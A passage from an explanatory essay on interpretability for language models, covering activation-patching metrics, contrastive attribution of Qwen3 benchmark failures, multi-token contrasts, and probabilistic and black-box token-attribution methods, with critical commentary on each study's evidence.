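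The researcher must choose how to measure "brings back". In a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn, Kevin Wang and colleagues used the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, compares this measure with the probability of the right name and with the KL divergence from the distribution in the first run.

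Wang and colleagues found several attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, that copy the right name to the output, and two that lower that name's logit. Zhang and Nanda looked for these two negative heads by patching. They found both when they measured the effect by logit difference or KL divergence, but only one when they measured it by probability.

In the run with the altered prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's, which here meant a fall of more than 0.027. The missed head lowered the probability by only 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability dropped to 0.0005, and they could not detect either negative head using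 probability. They could still detect both using the logit difference, because a logit can keep falling when the probability is already near zero.

Probability can also credit the wrong parts of the model. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. Like "from" in the dog example, it makes the right answer more probable without favouring it over the alternative. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head matters to the prediction but doesn't help choose between the names, and they recommend the logit difference partly because it excludes this head's effect.

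This effect can be large. In the factual-recall experiment from the first section, patching at the subject's last token had 4.3 times the effect of patching at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference. The logit difference therefore gives much weaker evidence that the model recalls a fact mainly at that last token.

KL divergence suits a researcher who wants to preserve everything the model does on a prompt. Arthur Conmy and colleagues used it in 2023 for automated circuit discovery, which tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that matter to the output. Zhang and Nanda consider KL divergence a reasonable choice for this purpose. Measuring by KL divergence would include the head that raises the logits of all names, since that head changes the distribution.

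But, like total sensitivity, the divergence doesn't show which answer a part pushes the model towards. In the two-layer example, removing either part of layer 2 gives a positive divergence, although one part raises the logit difference and the other lowers it.

Patching results also depend on how the prompt is altered. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that copy the right name when they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, but almost all their techniques found all three of these heads when they changed the first mentions of both names. Later parts of a model can also compensate for a change to an earlier part, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as self-repair. As a result, a head that directly contributes a large share of the logit difference may show only a small effect when patched.

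Patching requires a separate run for each connection, which is impractical for large models. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The KL divergence from the first run's distribution is at its minimum at that run, so its gradient there is zero, and derivatives taken there would give every connection a score of zero. A logit difference generally has a nonzero gradient at the same point.

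## Explaining wrong choices on real tasks, and choices longer than one token

Most tests of contrastive attribution use short sentences that come with a target and a foil. When a model fails a real task, its answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and someone must find the wrong token and a suitable alternative before there is a logit difference to explain. Tan and colleagues did this for failures on four public benchmarks, then used AttnLRP to trace each logit difference back to the input.

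### Finding the token where an answer goes wrong

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about form, such as avoiding commas. MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains short programming tasks. In GAIA2, agents use apps in a simulated environment. The GAIA2 failures came from Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and the other failures came from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

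The target is the earliest token that takes the answer off course from a correct result. Four large language models each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, two or more models named the same token in 56% to 74% of answers, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%. Tan and colleagues use the within-three-positions figure to show that the procedure is reliable. But a logit difference is computed at a single position, so being off by even one token means explaining a different prediction.

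The foil has to lead to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong token and the model continues from there. The researchers looked for such a token among the model's ten most probable candidates, then among those of a larger Qwen3 model, and otherwise chose one by hand. They kept only pairs with a logit gap above 1.

| Benchmark | Failures | No single wrong token found | No suitable foil found | Clean pairs |
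|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 0% | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 5% | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 6.7% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 43.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |

The other excluded cases were answers that never ended and pairs with too small a gap. The published percentages add up to more than 100 for three of the benchmarks. An appendix also reports only 57 clean cases for IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus combined, but the percentages imply about 145, so it is unclear how many cases some of the results are based on.

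This selection favours failures that replacing a single token can repair. It leaves out most failures in which the model lacked the necessary ability or accumulated several small errors. When Tan and colleagues tried other foils on 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This suggests that the exact foil matters little for the cases they kept, but it isn't evidence about the ones they excluded.

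### Reading the heatmaps

Here a positive score favours the wrong word and a negative score favours the foil. Two annotators viewed the scores as a heatmap and judged whether the scores explained the error. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap was enough to explain most errors. On MATH, many errors remained unexplained even after the annotators looked at the intermediate layers.

In one of the MATH failures, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20. After "1.4", it preferred the digit "0" to the correct "1". The error is in the arithmetic, which a score for each input token can't show. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining it may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

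Among the failures that could be explained, the most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that a relevant token had too little influence. In one IFEval prompt, the user asked for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. With " and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the prompt should have had a negative score, because it is a reason not to write a comma. Its score was clearly negative in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

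The paper describes the same case differently in its comparison of methods. There, AttnLRP gives high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", while a plain gradient highlights "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both descriptions could be right if "commas" had a large positive score, meaning that the mention of commas made the model more likely to write one. But then the instruction would have had the opposite of its intended effect, which is a different fault from having too little effect.

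The other common pattern is too much influence from an irrelevant token. In one EvalPlus task, the code had to return the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which could come in either order. The loop should have started from the smaller number, with "(min", but Qwen3-0.6B wrote "(a". The heatmap showed a strong influence from an earlier "(a" in the prompt, and that token had much less influence on Qwen3-8B.

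Saying that a token had "too little influence" requires a standard for how much would have been enough. Tan and colleagues selected cases with a positive logit difference, and the scores add up to roughly that difference, so the tokens favouring the correct word must have had less total influence than those favouring the error. An annotator who knows the correct answer can therefore nearly always find a relevant token that had too little influence. One possible standard is the token's influence in a larger model that answers correctly, but the smaller related model might have reached the same answer through other tokens.

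The annotators also found the patterns hard to identify. Working separately, they agreed on the pattern in 39% of IFEval cases, 40% of MATH cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. Picking at random among the three labels, the third of which covers failures with both faults, would give 33% agreement. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 83% of 24 EvalPlus cases. The main results use labels made after this discussion, but the paper reports the improved agreement only for EvalPlus.

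### Following the error through the layers

Another IFEval prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and then told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly and should then have written "<<" to begin its answer. Instead it wrote "First", the word that followed the request in the prompt. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<", which made "First" about 190 times as probable.

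In the heatmap, "First" had a large positive score, while "<<" and "brackets" had substantial negative scores. The model had evidently used the relevant tokens, so the researchers built an attribution graph to see why those tokens were outweighed. Each node in the graph is the hidden state at one position and layer, and each edge shows how much relevance passes between two nodes.

To compute the edges into a node with hidden state h, they take the gradient g of the logit difference with respect to h and hold it fixed. They then backpropagate h · g to an earlier layer and multiply the resulting gradients by the hidden states there. Each node needs its own calculation, but a graphics card can process several at once on copies of the same input. For a 63-token prompt, running 16 copies together cut the time from 0.26 seconds to 0.02. For a 1,508-token prompt, eight copies cut it from 6.2 seconds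 to 2.7, and 16 copies were slower than eight.

In the "First" case, the relevance of "<<" rose in magnitude from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16, partly due to the words "brackets such as", and briefly exceeded that of "First". After that, "First" contributed heavily to the last position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" did so only at layers 22 and 24, and the total for "First" was larger.

That total is nearly a restatement of the positive logit difference. The graph is more useful for suggesting where the competition took place, which activation patching at those layers could check. Tan and colleagues also recommend trying to correct such errors in the last six to eight layers, where relevance at the final position changed most in the 23 cases that needed a graph, but they didn't test any corrections. Relevance has to gather at the final position by the last layer anyway, because only the hidden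 state there produces the logits.

The graphs can also show the influence of the special token at the start of the text, which the heatmaps grey out. This token often has a very large score because it acts as an attention sink. In the graph for one MATH failure, most of the preference came from this token and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. Someone reading only the heatmap would be comparing the small scores that remained.

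### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues then ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of the 0.6B model. The logit differences mostly fell, and in most cases the larger models preferred the correct token. On average, the scores for the instruction clearly favoured the correct token in the larger models, but not in the 0.6B model.

They found a similar trend during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published intermediate versions. They collected failures after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on example answers, then attributed the same choices in later versions. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly for the task description and the model's earlier output. The instruction's scores fell more steadily. Training on pairs of better and worse answers moved all three further towards the correct token, and a final stage of reinforcement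 learning changed them little.

The researchers conclude that larger models and further training bring real improvements, and that the models weigh the relevant tokens correctly. Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since a logit difference that turns negative must come with more negative scores. The split between instruction, task and earlier output is more informative, because arithmetic doesn't determine which of these changes most.

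The selection also exaggerates the improvement. Almost any other model will do better on cases selected because one model got them wrong, even if it makes just as many mistakes overall. Also, when the 0.6B model produced no suitable foil, the researchers took one from a larger model's top ten candidates, usually a token to which the larger model already assigned a high probability. They could measure the first effect by collecting the 4B model's failures and running the 0.6B model on those.

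### Masking the tokens that favour the error

Tan and colleagues tested the scores by ablation. They took 60 failures from the four benchmarks and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong word was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with the older variant of LRP, which treats attention weights as constant. Both methods succeeded every time. A plain gradient took an average of 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

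This is better evidence than the heatmaps that the scores identify tokens the error depends on. But the comparison has no random baseline, and masking almost any important token can disrupt a prediction. The test also counts a success as soon as the wrong word is no longer the top prediction, even if the correct word doesn't replace it. If the gradient method used unsigned scores, as is usual, it would also have masked some tokens that favoured the correct word.

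The researchers suggest using the scores to find the parts of a prompt that need rewriting. But their most common diagnosis is that a relevant token had too little influence, which masking other tokens doesn't test directly. A better test would strengthen the relevant instruction, for example by repeating it or increasing the model's attention to it, and check whether the model then follows it.

### When the choice spans several tokens

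In the "no commas" case, one token determines whether the model breaks the rule, but many choices span several tokens. For example, the model might choose between "barking" and "making a noise". The probability of "making" also includes every other continuation that starts with it, such as "making a mess", so the logit difference between "barking" and "making" doesn't isolate the choice between the two phrases.

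For two whole answers A and B to a prompt x, the corresponding contrast is

log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] = Σₜ log p(aₜ | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − Σₜ log p(bₜ | x, b₁…bₜ₋₁)

Any tokens the answers share at the start cancel. The first tokens that differ contribute their logit difference, as before. After that, the two answers have different contexts, so the normalising terms no longer cancel and we have to use log-probabilities instead of raw logits.

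The first difference can even have the opposite sign from the total. Suppose that in the invented example the next word is "loudly" with probability 0.2 after "barking" and 0.8 after "crying". "Barking" is twice as probable as "crying", but "barking loudly" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, half the 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of "crying loudly". The first word contributes 0.69 to the log ratio and the second contributes −1.39, for a total of −0.69. A prompt word that explains why the model prefers "barking" to "crying" may have little to do with why it prefers "crying loudly" to "barking loudly".

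Tan and colleagues leave contrasts between phrases or reasoning steps to future work. Such contrasts would suit failures where errors accumulate, and possibly the 43.3% of EvalPlus failures where the team found no single wrong token.

### Earlier output becomes input

When the model chooses "loudly", the word "barking" is already in its input, so an attribution method can assign part of the score to "barking". Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The score for "noir" falls mostly on "Le chien est", which helps predict that an adjective comes next, but it falls on "black" if the method scores only the prompt tokens.

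The choice of eligible tokens separates three questions.

| Question | Quantity explained | Tokens that can get credit |
|---|---|---|
| What led to this token? | Its log-probability | Prompt and earlier output |
| Which prompt words led to it, given the earlier output? | Its log-probability | Prompt only |
| Which prompt words led to the whole answer? | Sum of all the tokens' log-probabilities | Prompt only |

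Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating an answer to the top question as an answer to one of the others. For example, suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the score for it falls on the summary's previous words. The source document may still have played a part, because it may have shaped those words and may also have influenced the invented fact directly.

In Nguyen's experiment on 120 questions, making the earlier output ineligible changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as their share of the total. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, only 56% of their top five tokens. The ranking changed because the experiment used Integrated Gradients and kept the earlier output at its real value along the whole path, instead of starting it from zero. A plain gradient would have given the prompt tokens the same scores either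 way, because it is always taken at the real input.

Holding the earlier output fixed leaves out the prompt's influence through that output. Summing over the whole answer recovers some of this influence, because the sum includes the prompt's effect on "barking" at the step where the model chose that word. To test this sum, Nguyen recommends changing the prompt and rescoring the original answer. Letting the model write new answers shows what it would have said instead. Two recent methods for whole answers each use one of these approaches.

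### The probability of one response

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token by its effect on the probability of one given response r. If v is the token at some position and c is the rest of the prompt, the score is

A = log [P(r | c, v) / P(r | c)]

The denominator is the probability of the response when we don't know which token fills the position. It averages over every token u in the vocabulary:

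P(r | c) = Σᵤ P(r | c, u) P(u | c)

A language model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't give P(u | c) directly. We use Bayes' rule to compute it, multiplying the probability of u after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens if u were there, then dividing by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

This form of ablation avoids an arbitrary blank by weighting each replacement by the probability the model gives it. Suppose only "dog" and "baby" could fill the place of "dog" in the dog prompt, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If "barking" has a probability of 0.6 after "dog" and 0.05 after "baby", the average probability of "barking" is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27, and "dog" scores log(0.6 / 0.27) = 0.80.

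A negative score means the response would be more probable on average if we didn't know the token. If "crying" has a probability of 0.3 after "dog" and 0.7 after "baby", its average is 0.54, and "dog" scores −0.59 for "crying". Subtracting one score from the other gives 1.39, which is how much "dog" raises the log ratio between the two responses. The same subtraction would contrast any two full responses, although Shilpika and colleagues explain only one response at a time.

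They tested eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters on seven prompts. One prompt gave a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when the probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled reply, and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score. When the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model answered more coherently. This is a useful check of the score, though on a single example.

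They also compared their method with five others on six of the models and report that it did better or nearly as well in most cases. Their four tests mostly measure how the probability of a fixed response changes when tokens are altered or removed, which is close to what the score itself measures. Seven prompts are also too few to rank the methods in general.

The researchers also found that tokens with scores near zero were usually easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. They take exceptions, which were more common in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, as a sign of incomplete training. But the finding is partly built into the formula, because the average in the denominator includes the original token, so the score can never exceed −log P(v | c). If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% certain, its score is at most 0.01, however much the response depends on it. A repeated instruction could therefore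 get almost no credit, a problem that ordinary ablation also has with redundant input.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a run for every token in the vocabulary at each position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so scoring the six words of the dog prompt would take about 300,000 runs. Shilpika and colleagues propose using only the most probable replacements, which should avoid most of these runs.

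### The distribution of sampled responses

Many commercial models don't give users the probabilities that such a score needs. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use only the text of the responses. They replace a word in the prompt with a close synonym, sample many responses to each version, and measure how much the two sets of responses differ.

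Comparing one response from each set wouldn't be enough, since two responses to the same prompt also differ by chance. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, so that two wordings of the same medical advice end up close together. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the score is

E = 2 × average d between the sets − average d within the first set − average d within the second set

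Subtracting the averages within each set removes the ordinary variation between responses. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle the responses between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. They average the results over several synonyms.

This is whole-distribution attribution for complete answers. Like total sensitivity, it needs no target or foil and doesn't show how the responses changed. It also misses some changes. The main experiments use the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If we scale every embedding to length 1 and write m and m′ for the averages of the two sets, the formula becomes

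E = ‖m − m′‖²

So two very different sets of responses score zero if their average embeddings are the same. Rauba and colleagues also tried straight-line distance, which doesn't depend only on the averages, and got similar rankings of the words.

In a software contract, "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had high scores, while "product" and "governed" had low ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model attends to the important terms. But the scores aren't adjusted for how much each replacement changes the prompt, and some words have no close synonym. The nearest substitute for "California" is presumably another state, which would change the governing law, so its high score may partly reflect a bigger change to the prompt.

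In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable. But the result could also mean that they sampled too few responses to detect a real effect.

They also ranked the words of a prompt with seven models and found little agreement. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to differences between the models, but their tests show that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuates when they sample few responses. Ranking the words twice with the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.
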